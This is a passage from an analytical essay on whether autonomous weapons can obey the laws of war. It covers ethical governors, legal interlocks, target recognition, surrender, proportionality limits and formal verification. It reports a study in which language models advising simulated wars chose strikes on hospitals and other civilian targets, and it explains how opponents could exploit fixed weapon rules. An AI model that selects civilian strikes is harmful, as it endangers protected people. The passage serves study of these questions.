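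### Proving that an action is permitted

Arkin's prototype uses propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with words such as "and" and "not". In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed a more ambitious approach, which Arkin's team cites as one model for the form of its rules. Under the 2006 proposal, engineers write an ethical code in deontic logic, which has symbols for what an agent ought to do and may do. The robot performs an action only if it can prove from the code that the action is permissible.

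Requiring a robot to prove that an attack is permitted can reverse the effect of missing information. If the code permits an attack only where there is no landmark nearby, a robot that can't rule one out holds fire, whereas Arkin's governor would probably let the attack through. The drawback is that a robot with patchy information might hardly ever fire.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes a non-military version of the governor that monitors interactions between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. It keeps the basic architecture but replaces the constraint reasoning with a rule-based system.

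### Checking the orders before launch

Brutzman, Davis and colleagues complained in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* that earlier designs were either too abstract or built into one particular robot in a way that nobody could repeat. The US Naval Postgraduate School, where they work, has developed an alternative that focuses on the mission orders. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) describe it in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report funded by the arms manufacturer Raytheon.

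Planners divide the mission into phases. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, and the orders specify what the vehicle does after each. A breach of an ethical constraint, or the prospect of one, counts as an exception. The planners write the orders in a structured language that both officers and machines can read. Software then translates the orders into a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and checks them for contradictions and missing steps. It might catch an order for the vehicle to follow a boat into waters that another order forbids it to enter. The planners then run the mission in simulation and revise it until it works.

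The group had learned to keep the logic simple. Its first underwater vehicle, Phoenix, ran a program in the 1990s that imitated the reasoning of a submarine commander, and the researchers concluded that nobody can, in general, prove that such reasoning is correct for a given mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they used a simpler program with a finite number of states, which let them check every possible outcome. But neither vehicle had ethical constraints, so their record at sea is little evidence of whether the constraints work.

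Brutzman and colleagues try the method on four imaginary missions: recovering a sailor who has fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship against pirates, and responding to a hospital ship that appears to be emitting a warship's signals. The last is the hardest, because an enemy has planted the signals to provoke an attack. If a robot swarm reacts immediately, it attacks the hospital ship and commits what the report calls a war crime. The ethical version of the orders prevents the attack by requiring a person to confirm the identification and authorise lethal force.

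This is a more realistic test than the cemetery, since the sensor data is misleading. The hospital ship survives because the orders require a person to look again. The consistency check alone wouldn't save it, since orders to sink anything that emits a warship's signals contain no contradiction. Requiring a second look is hard to combine with the report's other aim of controlling vehicles at long range when communications fail. Brutzman and colleagues allow people to give some of the authorisation in advance, which brings back the problem of the school bus in the empty fire zone.

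The Naval Postgraduate School's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, says the long-term aim is to show that no technological limit prevents people from giving robots the ethical constraints that already apply to humans. So far, the method can only give a commander good reason to think that the orders are clear and consistent. That is still useful, because muddled orders cause many problems in war.

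### Rules of engagement in English

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) lists ten rules of engagement for a military checkpoint, written in ordinary language. The system uses the rules to constrain a language model's decisions and to evaluate those decisions afterwards. One rule forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another requires the model to fall back on defensive monitoring when intent is ambiguous.

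Under a third rule, an operator's instructions cannot override the safety constraints or the rules of engagement. Arkin's design lets two people override such limits. The checkpoint system therefore gives its operators less power to override the rules, but it defines the rules less precisely. Arkin's programmers had to reduce "near a cultural landmark" to something a computer could test. The checkpoint system has no such definition of "hostile intent", so the model has to interpret the term each time.

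### Orders as executable legal clauses

The most recent proposal, from November 2026, treats the problem as one of legal authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), designed for AI agents in business and government as well as for military systems. An armed force would register each autonomous system and attach to it the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan as "smart legal instruments". Each paragraph of the order is paired with code that sets out a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. The document takes effect when an officer approves it, and the officer's name is recorded.

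A component called the legal interlock then checks each act before the machine performs it, much as the governor does. It can allow the act, deny it, forward it elsewhere or escalate it to a named person. For a serious class of attack, the instrument can require separate approval from a commander's interlock and a legal officer's interlock. Some clauses run on dedicated hardware inside the machine, so they still apply when the radio link drops. The commander sets limits on area, time and target type beforehand, and the machine's authority ends at those limits.

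The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. Four clauses run on board, and the drone won't carry out manoeuvres that break them. Two more run on a remote system once the link returns. A rescue drone doesn't raise most of the hard questions about force, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They also leave distinction and proportionality to the judgement of the commander and the legal officer, which software may inform but not replace. AULA therefore has no counterpart to Arkin's table of permitted damage.

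That restraint is probably wise, but it limits what the system can do when it is out of contact. If an attack needs a new judgement and nobody can reach the drone, the drone has to hold fire. If the officers made the judgement before launch, the drone applies it to whatever it finds later, which raises the same difficulty as the hospital ship. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses place no limits on anything their drafters forgot, and that poor drafting can cause more harm than it prevents. AULA's main advantage over the governor is that it records who approved which version of each order. This improves accountability more than it improves the machine's ability to tell a lawful attack from an unlawful one.

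### Has anyone fielded such a system?

None of the works describing these designs reports that a weapon in service uses one. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would use his architecture, and that researchers in his position hand in a project and get "little or no feedback". The Naval Postgraduate School's undated flyer *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* says that the group has demonstrated its ideas in tests and simulation and is working towards field experiments. Blycha and colleagues report that a supercomputer is running simulations of AULA, but these compare the harm that AI agents in general cause with and without it, and the results aren't out yet.

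## Can a machine tell when a rule applies?

Arkin's governor depends on other software for its facts, so better logic in the governor can't reduce errors in those facts. If the software misses a surrender, the robot shoots a man its rules required it to spare, and its log shows no breach. If the software reports a surrender that never happened, the robot spares an enemy it could lawfully have shot.

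### Combatants and civilians

According to *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics' core objection is that computers lack the human-level judgement needed to reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the roboticist Noel Sharkey argues more specifically that robots lack adequate sensors, a definition of "civilian" that can be written in code, and common sense about what is happening on a battlefield.

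The objection about sensors was stronger in 2012, when Sharkey wrote that cameras and infrared might show that something was a human but not much else. He thought even limited discrimination in narrow settings might take decades. Small drones now carry commercial computers that can recognize categories such as "military truck" or "person" after training on thousands of images, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

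The missing definition is a separate problem that better cameras don't solve. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) explains that Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as anyone who is not a combatant, and that civilians who join the fighting regain their protection when they stop. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe, and he looks much the same either way. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of a soldier who tells a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter by understanding their intentions.

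Programmers therefore need a substitute that sensors can measure. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, an article on surrender, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) suggests that a weapon might identify enemy soldiers by detecting a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This test might work fairly well between two armies in an empty desert. In Afghanistan it would also pick out Pashtun shepherds, who carry rifles, as Asaro (2016) points out in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, a draft paper on police robots.

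### Recognition in the war in Ukraine

In July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to International Business Times, investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area and that its software had then chosen the exact target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage with readable, unencrypted object-recognition code.

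If the investigators are right, the recognition may have worked correctly, since the drone was searching for propane tanks and found some. But a propane tank is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and a picture of the tank doesn't show whether it meets those conditions. Sharkey had described the same problem in the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that dives at any radar signal its database doesn't list as friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a school.

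The account of the strike comes from one side in a war and includes no error rate, so it can't show how often such drones misidentify objects. It also doesn't establish whether the Russian operators cared that the station was civilian. Ukrainian specialists are cautious about the technology too. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares camera images with stored examples and steers towards a match, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

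In much of Ukraine's drone fleet, a person still recognises the target. The operator marks it, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the signal, according to Dnes.bg's Bulgarian report *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. Following a marked truck is much easier than deciding whether it is a lawful target. But once the signal drops, the operator can't call off the attack if the crew climbs out with raised hands. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will remove people from targeting completely.

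### A toy car in the park

People can agree on the facts and still doubt whether a rule applies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. A general word has a core of clear cases, surrounded by others that its meaning doesn't settle. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture." In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he explained that legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in cases they never imagined.

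Hart asked whether a rule banning vehicles from a park applies to a toy car. A camera could identify the car perfectly, but someone would still have to decide whether the rule's purpose, perhaps peace and quiet, matters more here than a child's fun.

"Taking a direct part in hostilities" also has clear cases and disputed ones. A man firing a mortar is taking a direct part, and a baby asleep in the next house is not. Lawyers still argue about cases like the boy who phones in the position of an army patrol or the mechanic who repairs the fighters' truck. An engineer training a classifier has to decide these cases anyway, because each person must be labeled one way or the other.

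Lon Fuller, Hart's best-known critic on this point, argued that a rule's purpose matters even in cases that seem clear. He asked whether Hart's rule against vehicles in the park would stop local patriots from mounting a Second World War truck there as a memorial. Many towns display a tank on a pedestal, and a weapon with the rule "attack only tanks" could correctly identify one as a tank even though destroying it would be wrong.

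Soldiers face open texture too. A defender of fixed rules can also reply that a machine should act only in the core cases and leave everything else alone. This is sensible, but engineers must then describe the core in terms of things the machine can measure. The tank on the pedestal shows that this can be difficult even for an easily recognised object.

### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

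Even a classifier with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. In an invented example, a drone watches a town of 20 fighters and 980 civilians. Its operators can choose a lenient setting, which flags 95% of fighters and 5% of civilians, or a strict one, which flags 60% of fighters and 0.5% of civilians.

| Setting | Fighters flagged | Fighters missed | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
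|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| Strict | 12 | 8 | About 5 | 71% |

If the drone fires at everyone it flags, it kills 49 civilians and 19 fighters on the lenient setting. On the strict setting, it kills 44 fewer civilians, but seven more fighters escape and may attack someone the next day. Nearly three in ten of the people it attacks are still civilians. The drone selects these civilians as targets, unlike bystanders who die in an attack on someone else. To flag 19 fighters and only one civilian, the classifier would have to misidentify no more than about one civilian in a thousand.

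The general formula shows why the town matters as much as the software. If *p* is the share of fighters in the population, *s* the share of fighters the classifier catches and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are fighters is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the manufacturer tested the lenient setting on a crowd in which half the people were fighters, it could truthfully report that 95% of those flagged were fighters. With the same software, the figure falls to 28% in the town, where *p* is 2%. A certainty threshold like the one in Arkin's governor gives little protection here unless someone has adjusted the certainty scores for the place where the drone is flying.

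The problem gets worse the longer a weapon stays overhead. If the strict setting made independent errors each day, it would flag about 137 of the 980 civilians at least once in a month. Real errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a surveyor who carries a tripod, so fewer civilians would be flagged, but those people would be at risk again and again.

### Recognising surrender

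Surrender is hard to recognise, even for a weapon that can identify soldiers. Under Additional Protocol I, a force may not attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that a weapon can distinguish military from civilian targets. The weapon would still have to detect whether the soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up.

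He thinks a machine must also recognise what soldiers mean when they signal surrender. On his analysis, a soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control. The soldier also intends the enemy to see this, and the signal to be so clear that nobody could reasonably miss it. A sincere signal changes the soldier's status at once, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. The signals vary between countries and types of unit.

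Sparrow's argument about perception has weakened since 2015, when he wrote that even the best systems could not reliably recognize objects from a moving machine. Recognizing raised hands in a clear picture is no longer very hard, though smoke, darkness and distance still make it so. The argument about intention doesn't depend on the quality of the picture.

A drone acting alone usually can't take prisoners either. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* separates the attempt to surrender from its processing and completion, and both later stages normally require people. Sparrow thinks that if nobody comes to collect the surrendering soldiers, they may be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. He worries that armies would then suspect that every surrender to a machine was a trick.

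The machine could be required to match the actual record of soldiers, who sometimes don't bother to check, to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or to come close to perfection. Sparrow doesn't choose between these standards. People who care only about reducing deaths should accept the first, since any machine that beats the actual record saves lives. But he also points out that anyone who thinks a surrendering soldier has a right to protection should ask for at least reasonable effort, because an army owes him no less when it sends a robot than when it sends soldiers. That seems right, since the surrendering soldier did not choose which kind of enemy he would face.

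The need for recognition also depends on how long the weapon acts alone. A torpedo can travel for up to forty minutes, and the target ship might surrender in that time. Sparrow regards the destruction of that ship as a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that the person who fired had good reason to attack it. An underwater vehicle that hunts all military shipping across a wide area is different, because nobody has checked whether any particular ship has surrendered. Commanders can reduce the problem by shortening the time between launch and impact and narrowing the choice of targets.

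Another remedy is an electronic beacon that units switch on to surrender. This could work for ships, aircraft and tanks. But some militias probably wouldn't issue beacons to all their fighters, and a soldier who had lost his could not surrender to a machine that recognises only beacons.

### Opponents who know the rule

Fixed rules are attractive partly because people can read them in advance, but the enemy can read them too. Opponents may fake the condition that protects them, for example by pretending to surrender until the weapon moves away. They may hide the condition that makes them targets, as fighters do when they dress as civilians, or set up decoys that match the weapon's description of a target. They may also make a protective condition true by placing civilians around a military target. In that case the software recognizes the civilians correctly, and the opponent still gains from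 the rule.

Feigned surrender is a war crime, and it deceives human soldiers too. But soldiers who are tricked can warn the next unit within the hour, while every copy of a weapon with a fixed rule remains vulnerable to the same trick until someone changes the rule. Sparrow adds that if a unit had faked a surrender once and then signalled surrender again, the machine would need a very high degree of certainty before attacking, because the second signal might be sincere.

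An army could set its weapons to require stronger evidence of surrender before holding fire, but they would then kill more people who really were surrendering. It could instead publish the rules and keep the recognition settings secret, which would make cheating harder but would also make it harder for outsiders to check what the weapon does.

Enemies can exploit a rule without defeating its purpose. One proposal would let autonomous weapons attack only forces that are firing. Sparrow expects enemy troops to stop shooting whenever such a weapon comes within range, and he sees nothing treacherous in this. The weapon would be no use against troops moving into position without firing, but it would have stopped them from shooting without killing anyone.

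### When is a threat imminent?

Police may use lethal force only against an imminent threat to life that no lesser means can stop. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) uses the term "deadly design problem" for the task of designing a robot that may have to use violence. He accepts that engineers might build a system that recognises raised hands, but considers other parts of the legal test much harder.

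In a draft paper, Asaro notes that several American police shootings involved toy guns, and he doubts that a neural network would distinguish them from real ones any better than people do. Almost any object can also serve as a weapon. A robot that treated every possible weapon as a threat would always see a man on crutches as a threat, so it has to recognise whether he is using the crutch to walk or to hit somebody. People may also respond in unexpected ways. Asaro mentions a deaf man whom police shot for failing to obey spoken orders.

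Experts don't agree on what a threat looks like. In 1991, Los Angeles police officers beat Rodney King as he lay on the ground. At their trial, experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of his ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. An engineer who trains a robot on such footage has to choose between the labels police experts would give it and those the public would.

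A robot should have an easier task than a police officer in one respect. Asaro argues that a robot has no right to self-defence because it isn't a person, so it can wait while someone points a gun at it. It might also block a blow or stand between an attacker and a victim. This removes many of the situations in which police now shoot, though not those in which someone else is in danger.

In 2014, police in Albuquerque used a robot to release chemical munitions into a motel room, where an armed man then surrendered, according to an article excerpted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Two years later, police in Dallas used a robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman, the Policing Project recounts. In CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, the law professor Elizabeth Joh observes that the law on police force assumes human decisions about immediate threats,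 and asks what that means when the officers are far away.

Asaro wants researchers to stop designing any robots that use violent force against people. The difficulty of recognising threats is a good reason to stop designing robots that choose when to use force. It is a weaker reason to stop designing remote-controlled ones, because an officer still judges the threat, even if only through a camera.

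### Holding fire and choosing easier conditions

Human recognition has limits too. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* raises the possibility that a machine might sometimes do as well as, or better than, a soldier who is under fire or peering through smoke. This is quite plausible for a well-defined object such as a tank. For surrender or direct participation in hostilities, we would need to compare error rates for soldiers and machines under the same conditions.

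A machine can also hold fire in cases of doubt. Additional Protocol I already requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, though it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. A robot can wait longer than a soldier because losing it costs only money. But if it is guarding a convoy, waiting puts the people in the convoy at risk.

The most practical reply is to choose conditions that sensors can measure, such as a location, a speed or a radio emission. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) notes that operators are more likely to understand what will trigger a weapon if its target profile is fixed and simple, such as munitions in the sky. Sparrow likewise thinks the best prospect is to confine autonomous weapons to particular kinds of warfare. A tank crew typically surrenders by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out, which a machine might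 well recognise. Submarines surrender by surfacing and flying a white flag, and few civilian submarines could be confused with them.

Such conditions are still proxies for the legal ones. A radar emission is good evidence of a military target in the open sea but much weaker evidence in a city. Patriot missile batteries have shot down friendly aircraft, even though the incoming missiles they were meant to detect are distinctive. Someone therefore has to establish that the measurable condition matches the legal category where the weapon will operate, and check again when fishing boats move into the area or families return to a village.

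## Can proportionality be turned into a fixed threshold?

A weapon that identified every person correctly would still have to determine how many civilians an attack may kill. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans attacks whose expected civilian harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck find that the same ban is customary law in both civil wars and wars between states, so it also binds states that never joined the Protocol. A machine applying the ban would have to estimate the harm and the military advantage, then compare them.

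Harm is the easiest part of proportionality to put into numbers. Analysts can estimate how many people are in a building at a given hour and what a particular bomb would do to it. These estimates may be badly wrong, but investigators can compare them with the actual deaths afterwards. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting of about 20 military and legal experts. They broadly agreed that all civilian lives count equally and count for more than property, but disagreed about whether very serious property damage could ever outweigh a single death.

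Military advantage changes as a battle develops. A bridge is worth a lot while an enemy column is approaching it and much less once the column has crossed. The experts agreed that the number of deaths an army may lawfully cause in destroying a tank can differ from one war to another, even if the tanks are identical. The value of killing a commander depends on what he would have done next and how easily the enemy can replace him. A score assigned to a target may therefore be wrong within hours, and a weapon with a fixed rule would still use it.

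"Excessive" is harder still, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. Military manuals mostly give easy examples. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because the refugees are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump beside a field where a farmer is ploughing. Gisel's experts also discussed a strike expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, along with two junior commanders and about 15 civilians. One expert thought there was no clear answer, and most thought the law could work with that much room for judgment.

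In 2007, while training with US Army lawyers for a deployment to Iraq, Wright asked a panel whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. The answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was unreasonable. A weapon programmed with the first standard would be much more permissive than one programmed with the second.

### How American officers came to use numbers

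Armed forces have put numbers on parts of this judgement anyway. Officers, not the weapons, used these numbers as a guide when approving strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) set out the American procedure for estimating damage around a target. Such estimates account for the munition, location, time and how crowded the area is. Gisel notes that commanders treat them as a statistical aid for the harm side of the judgement only. French doctrine, published by the military centre CICDE (2014), also presents them as support for a decision rather than a restrictive framework.

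The American "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" went further by setting the maximum number of possible civilian casualties that a decision maker had the authority to accept in one strike (Adams, 2017). An officer who expected more had to ask someone more senior, who might be the regional commander, the defence secretary or even the president, according to Defense Daily. The cut-off determined who could approve a strike without settling whether it was proportionate.

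Defense Daily traces the idea of a fixed limit on civilian deaths to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when an American drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because four people near him might have been civilians, though Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, says they were bodyguards. A limit of six would have allowed the strike. Central Command then held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, and Gersten says the main purpose was to stop lawyers and other "second guessers" from challenging commanders.

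On this account the number began as a permission. It also wouldn't have answered the lawyer's question, which was who the four people were.

The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. It was reportedly 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008, according to earlier research cited in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). The limit also varied with the target. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. For much of Barack Obama's presidency, the limit for most targets was zero, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018 because, a spokesman told Defense Daily, it had not found them "effective or useful".

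### The limits reported in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that early in the Gaza war the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas fighter marked by a program called Lavender, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It said its officers assess the advantage and expected harm of each strike individually, and that it does not carry out strikes whose expected harm is excessive.

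The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an Israeli military order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement but said it had acted lawfully.

These accounts are partly compatible, since an officer can have a ceiling of 20 and still be required to judge each strike below it. They differ on how seriously officers made that judgement. Either way, people approved the strikes, so the reports concern targeting software and human orders rather than autonomous weapons. The reported ceilings rose with the target's rank, much as the permitted damage in Arkin's table rises with military necessity. Rank is a crude measure of military advantage, because a junior fighter about to launch a rocket may matter more that day than a commander in hiding.

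### Does a limit restrain or permit?

A number has advantages over a word like "excessive". Two officers on different shifts can apply the same limit, and an investigator can check whether the estimate exceeded it. A number is also faster to apply. Gersten says that discussions of a target took hours when there was time for them, whereas anyone can compare two numbers immediately. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch adds that an army that sets a number has to discuss civilian deaths before it enters a war. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily that there is strong evidence that lower limits lead to better outcomes for civilians.

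People may treat every strike under a fixed casualty limit as acceptable. Suppose the limit is 15 and a drone finds one enemy lookout in a building with 14 civilians. The strike is within the limit, even though killing the lookout may bring almost no military advantage. A human officer with the same limit still has a legal duty to weigh that advantage against the 14 civilian deaths. A weapon that has only the limit cannot make that comparison, so a casualty limit is much riskier as a weapon's only test than as an extra check on a person.

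Sending difficult cases to a senior officer may do little if that officer never refuses. Gersten recalls waking General Lloyd Austin at night for authority to accept 15 deaths, and says that Austin deferred to his judgement "100 times out of 100". The limit may still have had some use, since the prospect of waking a general could have discouraged weaker requests. Gisel's experts say that some coalitions bypassed such limits by having a country without them carry out the mission instead of the ally that would have needed higher approval.

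A fixed limit also has to be applied to an estimate of deaths, which may be far from the real number. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, says his team used old census figures for Iraq. He complains that the military no longer compares its forecasts with what happened, because it stopped investigating on the ground. In March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. The officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. Even a very strict limit won't protect people the estimate leaves out.

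A limit of zero expected civilian harm is a special case. It leaves no harm to weigh against the military advantage, so a programmer could code it without deciding what a life is worth, though somebody would still have to decide how small a risk counts as zero. The retired Air Force general David Deptula objects that a zero limit goes well beyond what the law requires and backfires, because it prolongs wars and gives the enemy time to commit more atrocities. That is a serious drawback in a campaign against a group like Islamic State. But officers who worked under a zero limit could ask permission to exceed it, and an autonomous weapon could be built to hold fire and refer such strikes to a person. This seems the most defensible use of a fixed number, although it gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

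### A ratio instead of a number

A fixed casualty limit ignores what the attack would achieve. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, try to include it. They take the steps that NATO commanders follow when choosing targets and assign each legal test to a separate piece of software:

1. The system lists the attacks available to it, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery.
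2. It removes attacks aimed at people or objects that the law protects.
3. It predicts the possible results of each remaining attack and their probabilities.
4. It scores each result for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians, then combines the scores into expected values.
5. It rejects attacks whose expected harm is too high for the expected advantage. A coefficient, *p*, marks the point at which harm becomes excessive.
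6. It applies two tests for reducing harm, along with the limits in weapons treaties and the commander's own requirements.
7. It ranks whatever is left by military advantage. If nothing is left, it has no lawful attack that meets the commander's goals.

One of the harm-reducing tests requires the system to choose the less harmful of two targets that offer a comparable advantage. As written, the formula applies only when the two advantage scores are exactly equal, which would rarely happen with finely graded scores. An engineer could fix this by deciding how close the scores must be to count as comparable.

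The calculation in step 4 is simple. If *qᵢ* is the probability of result *i* and *vᵢ* is its score, the expected score is

*E* = *q*₁*v*₁ + *q*₂*v*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*v*ₙ.

Suppose an attack has a 98% chance of killing no civilians and a 2% chance of setting off hidden munitions and killing 100. If the score simply counts deaths, the expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2 deaths, the same as for an attack certain to kill two civilians. A commander might reasonably treat those attacks differently.

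The model also leaves out results with no "reasonable chance" of occurring. If someone sets the threshold for this at 5%, the calculation omits the explosion and the expected harm falls to zero. A very low threshold would avoid this, but it is another number somebody has to choose.

The commander sets the goals, expressed as minimum scores for military advantage and other values, and decides which tests to delegate. He also remains responsible for knowing how reliable the device is and for limiting where it operates. The scores can come from a written formula or from a learning system trained on results that people have labelled with numbers. Zurek and colleagues say the key difficulty is assigning these scores rather than balancing them. All commanders would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but reasonable commanders may disagree about whether to strike an enemy headquarters meeting in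 a museum or in a hotel with civilians inside. If the people labelling the data disagree in the same way, the system may learn a compromise that none of them would defend.

A companion paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), presents an experimental verification of such a system. An experiment can show that software applies its tests correctly, but not that *p* has the right value. Nallur wrote in 2020 that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality. The newer model doesn't really refute this, because people still make the inference when they choose the scores and the coefficient.

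Zurek and colleagues concede that commanders could probably not explain the exact weight they give to each additional death, whereas anyone with access to the device could read its coefficient. They also suggest working out the weights from many past cases. Gisel's experts noted that advanced militaries document their targeting decisions, so the data may exist, but some experts wanted those records to stay secret even after a war, in case future enemies exploited them. If the weights came from the records of one army that had been too willing to accept civilian deaths, the device would reproduce that bias.

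### What language models chose

A language model could judge each attack without anyone setting a coefficient. Drinkall tested how three models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, chose targets in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model played all six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each turn, the model chose three actions for each country from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to bombing. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The models represented software that advises commanders, so the study did not test an autonomous weapon.

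He measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals, and on dual-use targets, such as power stations, which an army may attack only in some circumstances.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with a civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
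| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

A simulation contained 252 actions if every country used all of its actions, so strikes on civilian targets made up only about 1.4% of the total even for LLaMA-3.1. That rate is still far too high for a plan that nobody checks. The number of civilian strikes differed statistically significantly between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, while GPT-4o's count did not differ clearly from either.

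To measure moral risk, Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counted as 5, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. He then calculated the average expected deaths per strike for each model and the highest number for any one strike in each simulation. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 28.4 expected deaths per strike and Gemini-2.5 averaged 17.6. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

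The rise suggests that a short test could miss how a model behaves later in a crisis. But half of the available actions were military strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. Developers have also released much more capable models since then.

His casualty scores also show why a cut-off can't replace the other laws of war. A limit of 30 would have blocked every civilian target on his list, because the lowest score among them was 64. But a real strike on a refugee camp that was expected to kill only three people would pass the same limit and still be unlawful.

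The benchmark scores only harm, so it does not test proportionality. A researcher could test proportionality by keeping expected deaths constant, varying the target's military value, and checking whether the model refuses the strike when that value is low.

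## Can a robot be proved to obey its rules?

Drinkall's simulations recorded what three language models did, but they don't establish what the models would do in another simulated war. Formal verification aims to give a firmer guarantee. Engineers write a requirement in logic, describe the program just as precisely, and use mathematics to check whether the program meets the requirement in every case the description covers.

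The most common technique is model checking. Software works through every possible run of a program, or of a model of the program, and reports any run that breaks the requirement. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, computer scientists at Liverpool and later Manchester, have applied it to machines that choose between more and less ethical actions. They check the program itself, so they could catch a typing error that reversed a robot's priorities.

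### An emergency landing

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Harming people is the worst thing it can do, followed by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property.

| Landing site | Principle broken |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
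| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

The program chooses the plan that breaks the fewest and least serious principles. Some landing sites may be unavailable in an emergency, so the researchers checked the program's choice for every combination of available sites. They confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available. The original study, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), showed that such a program picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

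Nallur objects that this method assumes a single context, which the designers have foreseen, and a single plan that could apply. He seems to be wrong about the single plan, since the aircraft chooses among several. But someone did have to list the landing sites and the harm that landing on each would do, so the proof doesn't cover a site missing from the list, such as a frozen lake.

### What the program believes

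A "belief" here is just an entry in the program's data, such as "this field is empty". Engineers would ideally prove

always (nothing bad happens),

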